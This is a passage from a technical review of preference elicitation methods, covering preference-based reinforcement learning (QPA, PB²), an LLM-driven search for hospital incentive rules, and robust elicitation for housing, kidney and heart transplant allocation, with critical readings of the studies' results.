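PASTEL requires designers to list the features that matter, whereas PEBBLE and similar methods learn a reward from comparisons of short clips. As a policy trains on that reward, it produces new clips to compare, and the old ones stay in storage. Designers must then choose whether users compare recent clips or a wider selection.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for asking the user about recent clips. Many methods choose questions that should improve the reward model as a whole, for example by picking clips on which several reward models disagree. But the current policy may never visit the situations in those clips, and then a better reward there does little to improve its training. In their example, a robot is trying to pick up blocks, and the user gives feedback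 on how to avoid harming people. The feedback is sensible but does not help the robot learn to grasp.

They demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent that had to cross a square as quickly as possible. They ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing clips: at random from storage, by disagreement between reward models, and from recent behaviour. The random and disagreement rules often selected clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. Recent clips led to better performance. The reward learned from them discouraged detours more strongly, which helped the agent reach the goal, even though it did not accurately match the true reward.

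The method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes two changes to PEBBLE that take about 20 lines of code. It draws questions only from the policy's most recent runs, and trains the policy on a mixture of recent experience and all stored experience, so that training concentrates on behaviour the user has just judged.

To test whether some questions should explore other possibilities, Hu and colleagues drew 20 or 50 per cent of them from the whole store and the rest from recent runs. Performance on simulated walking and running tasks declined. They also use their argument to explain why elaborate rules for choosing questions often do little better than random choice. PASTEL's result with random pairs fits that pattern, although PASTEL had already removed the dominated trees.

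The test is good evidence against asking about old clips, but weaker evidence about varied candidates in general. The store contains the policy's own history, including its early, clumsy behaviour. If a delivery robot has always used the corridor, its old clips may show it bumping into the walls but will not show it crossing the courtyard well. Hu and colleagues did not test questions about competent alternatives that the current policy had never tried.

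### Training three policies on one learned reward

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that QPA concentrates too heavily on what its current policy does. If the early answers favour a mediocre route, the policy follows that route, later questions compare slightly different versions of it, and the user never sees a better one. PB² therefore trains three policies at once, all on a reward learned from the same user's answers.

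One of the three policies, the reference policy, maximises the learned reward. Each of the other two also receives a bonus for behaving differently, but only while its return (total reward over a run) is at least 0.9 times the reference policy's. This applies the competence threshold to a learned reward.

To calculate the bonus, PB² trains a discriminator, a neural network that looks at a state and guesses which policy produced it. If q(i|s) is the probability it gives to policy i in state s, and N is the number of policies, then

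bonus = λ × [log q(i|s) − log(1/N)]

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the bonus and was 0.25 for the walking and running robots. Suppose one of three delivery robots often crosses the courtyard, and the discriminator assigns that robot a probability of 0.8 there. The robot's bonus is then 0.22. In a corridor that all three use equally, the probability is one third and the bonus is zero. In a place the other robots visit much more often, the probability might be 0.1, which would make the bonus −0.30.

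PB² runs as follows:

1. Let all three policies explore without a reward, as PEBBLE does.
2. Show the user random pairs of recent clips from the three policies.
3. Fit one reward model to all the answers so far.
4. Copy the reference policy into the other two, and suspend the bonus while they adjust to the new reward.
5. Train all three, restoring the bonus for those above the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the questions run out.

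Because of step 4, PB² does not build up a lasting pool of different policies. The three have to diverge again after each round, and their differences are used to produce better questions, not a range of final recommendations.

The threshold is also only as reliable as the learned reward. If no answer has yet taught the model that people dislike noise, a noisy robot can pass. The reward model's output ranges from −1 to 1, so returns can be negative. When they are, the other policies have to outperform the reference policy before they receive any bonus.

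### How much the extra policies helped

Driss and colleagues compared PB² with QPA, PEBBLE and RUNE, which encourages the policy to explore where its reward models disagree. They also tested a version with no bonus and three policies, each following its own reward model. A program answered the questions according to a hidden reward. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach the far corner of a square, and in PointMaze it had to find its way through a maze. The table shows average true returns and standard deviations over five runs, rounded to whole numbers. Higher returns are better.

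| Task and number of answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | Three reward models, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 | −321 ± 95 |
| Navigation, 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 | −168 ± 46 |
| Navigation, 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 | −214 ± 79 |
| Navigation, 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 | −116 ± 14 |
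| PointMaze, 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 | 30 ± 57 |
| PointMaze, 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 | 73 ± 26 |
| PointMaze, 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 | 118 ± 71 |
| PointMaze, 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 | 107 ± 75 |

PB² had the highest average in six of the eight rows. QPA and the version without a bonus did better with ten answers in the navigation task, and PB² had the lowest average with eight answers in the maze.

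The spreads of PB² and QPA overlap in every row, but there could still be a real difference between their averages. With 4 answers in the navigation task and 20 in the maze, PB²'s lead over QPA is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of an advantage. Other leads are much weaker. With 6 answers in the navigation task, PB² is ahead of PEBBLE by only about half a standard error. PB²'s average also fell from −141 to −179 when the number of answers rose from 6 to 8, which suggests that chance has a large effect on results from five runs.

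Recordings from the maze show how the extra policies can help. After the same four initial answers, both QPA and PB² favoured the upper-left part of the maze, which was not the best route. QPA still favoured it after 20 answers. In PB², one of the three policies had found a better route by the twelfth answer. When the user compared it with the others, the reward model learned to favour that route, and by the sixteenth answer all three policies were heading towards it. This clearly illustrates the advantage that Driss and colleagues claim, but the averages in the table are a better guide to how often it occurs.

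The experiments also covered four walking and running tasks, with 100 to 1,000 answers per task and ten runs each. When the simulated user made no mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. PB² without its bonus behaved much like QPA, so training several reward models on the same answers did not by itself produce usefully different policies. On one walking task, a bonus coefficient between 0.1 and 0.25 worked best, while no bonus and a coefficient of 1 both did worse. Three or four policies did better than two, but a fifth brought no clear benefit.

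The extra training is slow. PB² took 7 to 21 hours on a single graphics processor for the walking and running tasks, while the other methods took half an hour to two hours. Driss and colleagues trained the three policies one after another and expect parallel training to save time.

These results contradict Hu and colleagues' evidence less directly than they may seem to. PB² builds on QPA's code and also asks about recent behaviour, but it can draw on three current policies. Its alternatives come from policies whose learned reward it keeps close to the reference's, whereas Hu and colleagues' exploratory questions came from stored behaviour. PB² also performed competitively in some tasks without the restriction to recent clips, so how much recency matters may depend on the task and on how the method generates its candidates.

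### Simulated mistakes and similar behaviour

PB²'s largest reported advantage came when the simulated user made mistakes. On the walking task, its return was about 750, compared with roughly 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The user answered at random whenever

|R₁ − R₂| < ε × max(R₁, R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two clips' true returns and ε was 0.1. For example, clips with returns of 100 and 91 would get a random answer, while clips with returns of 100 and 85 would always get the correct one.

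Driss and colleagues conclude that more distinct behaviour makes it easier for people to give consistent answers. But the formula for the simulated user's answers depends only on how good the clips are, not on how different they look. If one robot takes the corridor and another the courtyard, and both earn the same return, the simulated user chooses at random, even though a person could easily tell the clips apart. If two clips look almost identical, but one robot holds the parcel more securely and earns a much higher return, a person may miss the difference, but the simulated user never does. The experiment therefore leaves out the problem of overlooked differences that Xing identified.

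The threshold makes the result harder to interpret. If the learned reward matched the true one, and two policies earned 100 and 90 on every clip, their returns would be right at the edge of the range in which answers become random. Policies any closer to the reference would produce only random answers. The useful answers must therefore come from larger differences in true return, which can arise because performance varies from clip to clip, because the learned reward is wrong, or because a policy is still below the threshold.

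The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that PB² learns well when people cannot rank clips of similar value. Testing whether varied behaviour helps people see differences would require real users, or simulated users whose mistakes depend on how similar the clips look. Either test should also record whether the visible differences are the ones that matter to the user.

### Varying the starting policies in a search for hospital rules

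More direct evidence on the effect of the starting pool comes from a search that involved no preference questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated a hospital whose administrators set rules for staff incentives, capacity and bonuses. The care teams responded in their own interest, for instance by turning away difficult patients or by up-coding (reporting a more serious condition to get a higher payment).

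Each candidate was a short program containing the administrators' rules and some settings for how the teams responded. A language model edited the programs over 200 steps, and the simulator scored each new version. The score rose with the hospital's funds and reputation and fell for unsafe waiting, up-coding, rejected patients, insolvency and results that varied too much between runs.

The full starting library had nine programs: a neutral one, a fixed set of standard rules, one that pursued profit, one that pursued quality, three that emphasised access to care, and two that differed in how aggressively they coded patients. The researchers repeated the search with smaller libraries:

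| Starting library | Best starting program selected | Best program from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral program only | 13.545 | 13.351 |
| Without the profit-oriented programs | Not reported | 13.401 |
| All nine programs | 13.607 | 13.876 |

When the search started from the neutral program alone, its result was worse than that program. When it started from all nine programs, it improved on the best of them by 0.27. The final program cut the rejection rate from the original profit-seeking program's 6.8 per cent to 3.3 per cent and eliminated up-coding, while keeping about three quarters of the funds. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search can refine the kinds of program in its library but did not discover this successful kind from scratch.

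The result supports giving a search several different starting points, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from having one good program. Leaving out the profit-oriented programs removed most of the benefit, even though the library still contained other kinds. A search that started from only the best program, at 13.607, might have done as well as one that started from all nine, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

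Chance may also have contributed, because the comparison gives one figure for each library and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated searches. In a separate run of 300 steps, the first improvement on the neutral program appeared only at step 198, so a search that stops at step 200 could easily miss such a late improvement.

This search also had the advantage that the simulator could score every program against a known objective, whereas PASTEL has to estimate the objective from a user's answers. A varied starting pool could help PASTEL by providing better material for new policies and better questions about the user's weights, but the hospital experiment tests only whether it provides better material.

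## Fixed pools with real users, and elicitation without a pool

PASTEL can add policies while the user answers, but a public agency often has to choose from a list it has already simulated. In the United States, a committee compares the simulated outcomes of many possible rules for allocating donor kidneys before choosing one. Several researchers have designed questions for this kind of choice, and one of their methods has been tried on real people. In a 2026 study of heart transplants, researchers instead asked people about outcomes that no existing policy produces, and built a policy afterwards.

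### Planning questions against the worst case

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* uses the allocation of housing to homeless people in Los Angeles as its main case. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. The researchers used historical data to generate candidate allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and how easy they are to understand.

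Their method makes the cautious, worst-case recommendation described earlier, and also plans the questions around it. If W is the set of preference weights that fit the answers, it chooses a fixed number of questions by solving

max over questions [ min over answers [ max over policies in the pool [ min over w in W of u(π; w) ] ] ]

The two innermost parts are the worst-case recommendation. The method looks for the questions that lead to the best result if the user gives the least helpful answers. The number of possible answer patterns doubles with every question, and the problem is NP-hard in general. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the method plans a series of questions, asks the first, and plans again.

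The same approach can instead minimise worst-case regret, and the researchers found that this changes which questions are best. The robot example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the pool contains A, B and C, and users make no mistakes.

| Question | Guaranteed utility | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| A or B | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| C or B | 6.0 | 1.0 |

No question can raise the guaranteed utility, because the user's speed weight might be one half, and at that weight no policy in the pool has a utility above 6.0. A designer who plans by guaranteed utility therefore has no reason to prefer one question to another, but one who plans by regret would ask about A and B.

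### Twenty kidney policies

Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, applied the regret version to kidney allocation. Each of their 20 candidate policies ranks patients by a weighted score based on time on dialysis, expected life years gained from a transplant, immune sensitivity and age. The official simulator produced 22 outcomes for each policy, such as the number of transplants by age, race and blood type.

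The questions in this study are ratings. The policymaker sees one policy and says how much they like it, from 0 to 1. The method interprets the rating of policy i as

rating = (u · f(i) + M) / 2M + error

where u is the list of unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, f(i) is the policy's feature vector, and M is the largest sum of absolute feature values in the pool. A limit Γ applies to the errors in the ratings of all 20 policies, added together.

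On a scale where 1 is the worst-case regret with no questions and 0 is the regret after asking about every policy, eight questions reduced the regret from 1 to 0.40 when Γ was zero, from 1.16 to 0.68 when Γ was 0.05, and from 1.32 to 0.90 when Γ was 0.1. Even the largest of these limits is very strict, since it allows a single rating to be off by 0.1, or all 20 to be off by 0.005 each. Few people could rate a policy with 22 outcomes so precisely, and with realistic errors, eight ratings might guarantee very little.

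To keep the calculation manageable, the method considers only K possible final recommendations when it plans the questions. With K above 5, its questions gave lower worst-case regret than over 90 per cent of randomly chosen question sets. All these results were computed without a policymaker answering any questions. The journal version, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2025), keeps a kidney case study and adds synthetic tests in which the recommendation is a set of continuous quantities rather than an item on a list.

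### The COVID-19 study on Mechanical Turk

Johnston and colleagues tested the pairwise method, with guaranteed utility as its goal, on the 193 online workers described earlier. The pool held 25 randomly generated decision trees. Participants compared the trees on 14 outcomes and could say they were indifferent.

The baseline chose its questions at random. When people finally compared the two methods' recommendations, 94 preferred the one from the robust method, 61 preferred the one from random questions, and 38 (about 20 per cent) were indifferent. If the methods were equally good, a gap this wide among the 155 who had a preference would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The lead of 33 people, or 21 per cent of the 155, doesn't show how much better the robust method's policy was for the people who preferred it.

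This evidence is unusually direct because the participants judged the recommendations themselves, and the result does not depend on assuming a linear utility or any model of mistakes. The indifferent answers are harder to interpret, because some participants may have faced two policies that were about equally good for them, while others may have been unable to weigh 14 rows of figures against each other.

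The comparison tests only how the questions were chosen, since both methods drew on the same 25 policies. These were randomly generated trees, so nothing ensured that they were competent or covered different priorities. A participant who preferred the robust method's policy may still have wanted one that was not in the pool, and the comparison would not measure this approximation error. Offering similar participants a second pool of 25 trees, chosen for competence and variety, would have tested the pool as well.

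### Asking about outcomes instead of policies

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to a common way of consulting people about organ allocation, which is to ask which of two patients should get the organ. They argue that this confuses means with ends. Someone may think that disadvantaged patients should have priority without knowing how that rule would affect the number of deaths on the waiting list. Their questions therefore describe the results of a whole system, using six objectives:

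- average life years gained per donor heart
- the share of waiting patients without a transplant who survive a year
- the share of waiting patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients whose blood type or immune system makes matching difficult
- the average distance that a heart travels

Each question shows two lists of outcomes and the differences between them, and participants can answer that the choice is too close to call. The lists are hypothetical, and there may be no policy that could produce them. Shao and colleagues' method also computes the final policy after the questions, but its questions use policies that could be run.

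#### How the two phases work

The first phase narrows the range of possible weights. At each step, it takes a central point in the remaining range and constructs two outcome profiles that would be equally good for someone with those weights. The user's choice between them then rules out the weights on one side of that point. The table applies this to the robot user with a speed weight of 0.3, taking the midpoint as the centre. Each profile lists speed, then gentleness.

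| Possible speed weights | First profile | Second profile | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (7, 4) | (4, 7) | Second |
| 0 to 0.5 | (4, 7) | (1, 8) | First |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | (5.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 6.5) | Second |

After three answers, the speed weight must lie between 0.25 and 0.375. With six objectives, this phase works well at first but can stall before the estimate is precise, and nothing guarantees how many questions it will need.

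The second phase provides that guarantee. It relies on a geometric fact: if all profiles are scaled to length one, the profile a user likes best points in the same direction as their weights. For the robot user, the best profile of length one is (0.39, 0.92), which has the same proportions as 0.3 and 0.7. To find the weights, the method can therefore search for the favourite profile:

1. Cover the space of profiles with a fine grid. For the heart study, this took millions of profiles.
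2. Remove every profile that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights still possible.
3. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles and have the user rank it through pairwise questions.
4. Use the ranking to remove more profiles, and update the favourite.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until few profiles remain, then find the best of them.

For d objectives and a permitted error of ε in the weights (scaled to length one), any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to d log(1/ε). The expected number for the two-phase method is at most proportional to

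d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions in the first phase. Doubling the objectives therefore makes this limit slightly more than four times as high. Both results assume a linear utility. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that, if utilities can take any shape that rises with each objective, finding the best outcome for just two people together can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with d.

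In simulations with six objectives, the method needed fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as a rival with a nearly optimal bound. When the simulated users made errors, its estimate was 30 per cent closer to the true weights than the rival's, but the errors still made it much less accurate. At the highest noise level, Zilberstein and colleagues report only that the distance from the true weights stayed below 0.35 (an angle of about 20 degrees), while the target was 0.05. For the robot user, an error of 0.35 could move the estimated speed weight from 0.3 to 0.49 and change the recommendation from B to C.

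#### Forty questions and a new policy

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questions, answering 39.8 on average (range 17 to 74). Up to 30 of these came from the first phase. The researchers excluded people who stopped early, after 8.3 questions on average, so the results describe only those who finished.

Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. Counting predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in utility as correct raised the second figure to 93.6 per cent, so most of the errors were small.

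The researchers had language models predict the same answers for the 13 participants who had explained their choices in words, using those explanations and the earlier choices. The best model got 79.2 per cent right, compared with 82.3 per cent for the linear weights, a difference of four answers out of 130. The test shows that these language models did not improve on the weights. It is weaker evidence that people's utilities are linear, because the researchers did not fit a specific alternative, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate.

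The average weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.12 or less for each of the others. People disagreed considerably. The standard deviation was 0.20 for survival and 0.16 for hard-to-match patients, whose average weight was only 0.10. The country needs a single policy, so the researchers optimised for the average weights.

To build the policy, they used past records to calculate the best possible allocation in hindsight, then trained a neural network to imitate its decisions without knowing later events. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it on the rest of that year. The "greedy" policy in the table gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years from it.

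| Outcome | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplants, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplants, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
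| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. Anyone who gives distance little weight should therefore prefer it, whatever their other weights, so its advantage over the current policy barely depends on the elicitation. Its advantage over the greedy policy does depend on the elicitation, and is only 0.011 in utility, because the greedy policy already achieves about nine tenths of the improvement. That is far smaller than the differences at which the learned weights often mispredicted individual answers, although averaging over 26 people should cancel some of the error.

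The ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 also depend on where the utility scale has its zero, as competence thresholds do. Adding 0.3 to every utility would change them to 0.79 and 0.97 without changing anyone's preferences. Measuring how much of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight a new policy closes avoids this problem. The greedy policy closes 77 per cent of the gap and the optimised one closes 84 per cent. All these figures are based on the elicited utility. A final comparison like the one in the COVID-19 study, with the outcomes of the current, greedy and optimised policies side by side, would show whether people agree with that utility.

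### What each design depends on

A method with a fixed pool can stop asking questions once further answers would not change its recommendation. If the robot user picks B over C, their speed weight must be below 3/7, and B is the best policy in the pool. The designers would learn more than they need for this choice by asking the three hypothetical questions above.

The extra information becomes useful when the options change. Suppose the designers later build the robot that scores 3 for speed and 8.8 for gentleness. It is better than B for anyone with a speed weight above 1/6. Knowing that a user's weight is between 0.25 and 0.375 is enough to choose the new robot over B without another question, but knowing only that it is below 3/7 is not. Zilberstein and colleagues make this argument for heart transplants, where the achievable outcomes change with the supply of donors, the patients and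 medical practice. Viappiani (2026), in *Towards Long-term Preference Elicitation*, describes the general problem as learning preferences without knowing exactly which decisions lie ahead. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that hypothetical options never make a better next question than real ones, because the theorem assumes a known set of options.

People can also put effort into answering hypothetical questions about trade-offs that never arise. In Zilberstein and colleagues' example screen, survival on the waiting list is 53.5 per cent in one option and 67.4 per cent in the other. In the simulation, the four policies differed by only 0.3 percentage points on this outcome, yet it received the second-highest weight. Answers about survival would matter if a future policy could improve it substantially, but they did little to distinguish the four policies tested.

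A wrong assumption about the shape of the utility is also more dangerous when users never see the real options. The earlier customer, who insists on a gentleness of at least 5 and otherwise wants speed, gives the same three answers in the table above as the user with a speed weight of 0.3. The method would therefore recommend B, with a speed of 2, when the customer wants C, with a speed of 6. Direct questions about the pool would avoid this mistake, because the customer would pick C over B and then C over A. With a large pool, though, a method that fits linear weights to a few answers can still misjudge policies it never showed.

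Learning the utility first also requires a good optimiser, because with a poor one even accurate weights could lead to a policy worse than one already in the pool. In the heart study, perfect foresight sets an upper limit on what any policy could achieve in the simulation, so the optimised policy falls at most 5 per cent short of the best possible by the elicited utility. The kidney and COVID-19 studies have no such limit, and measure success only against other choices from the same pool.

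Both designs rely on simulated outcomes. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that optimised heart policies need to allow for incentives. If hospitals changed how they list patients or accept organs in response to a new rule, a simulation that replays the events of 2019 would predict the wrong outcomes. People's preferences over outcomes could remain valid, but the designers would have to search again for the policy that produces the outcomes people prefer.

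### How the menu can shape the answers

Whoever selects the pool influences the outcome even when users answer perfectly. If an agency leaves out B, the example user will choose C in every comparison, and the record will look like strong support for C. The methods also assume that a user who prefers A to B would do so whatever else is in the pool.

Research on consumer choice gives reasons to doubt this. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not than the other, makes people more likely to choose the first alternative. For the robot, a policy with a speed of 1 and a gentleness of 8 would be a decoy, because B dominates it and A does not. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes, as C does between A and B. No linear utility can produce either effect, so an elicitation method would wrongly treat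 them as information about the weights.

Pairwise questions offer some protection against decoys because they show no third option, though people may remember options from earlier questions. Choices among ICPL's six videos or Community Alignment's four replies are more exposed. Removing dominated policies removes the clearest decoys, but policies that are only just undominated remain and may still act as decoys.

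Ratings are prone to anchoring, in which a reference point pulls people's numerical judgements towards it. The kidney formula makes the pool the reference point, because M depends on the candidates. With A, B and C in the pool, M is 12, and the example user should rate B at 0.79. If the designers add a robot that scores 10 on both features, M rises to 20 and the correct rating for B falls to 0.67. A user who still answers 0.79 would appear to value B at 11.5 points, which is more than the formula's weights allow. The method would then have to treat part of the answer as error. Comparisons between two policies avoid this problem.

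How the options are displayed also matters. The heart study's screen converts survival rates into deaths, so one option shows 692 fewer deaths a year. This makes the stakes easier to understand, but it may also have contributed to the high weight on survival. Johnston and colleagues checked whether choices were affected by the order in which policies were presented or the side of the screen on which they appeared. Such checks can reveal a habit of clicking on the left, but they cannot show whether the same people would have expressed different priorities if given a different set of 25 policies.

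An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of two pools. Both would contain A, B and C, but one would add decoys that favour A and the other decoys that favour B. After answering several questions about their own pool, everyone would choose between A and B. If the pool has no influence, the two groups should choose A equally often, apart from chance. If 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would choose A, detecting that difference fairly reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group. The total would be about four times the number who took part in the COVID-19 study.
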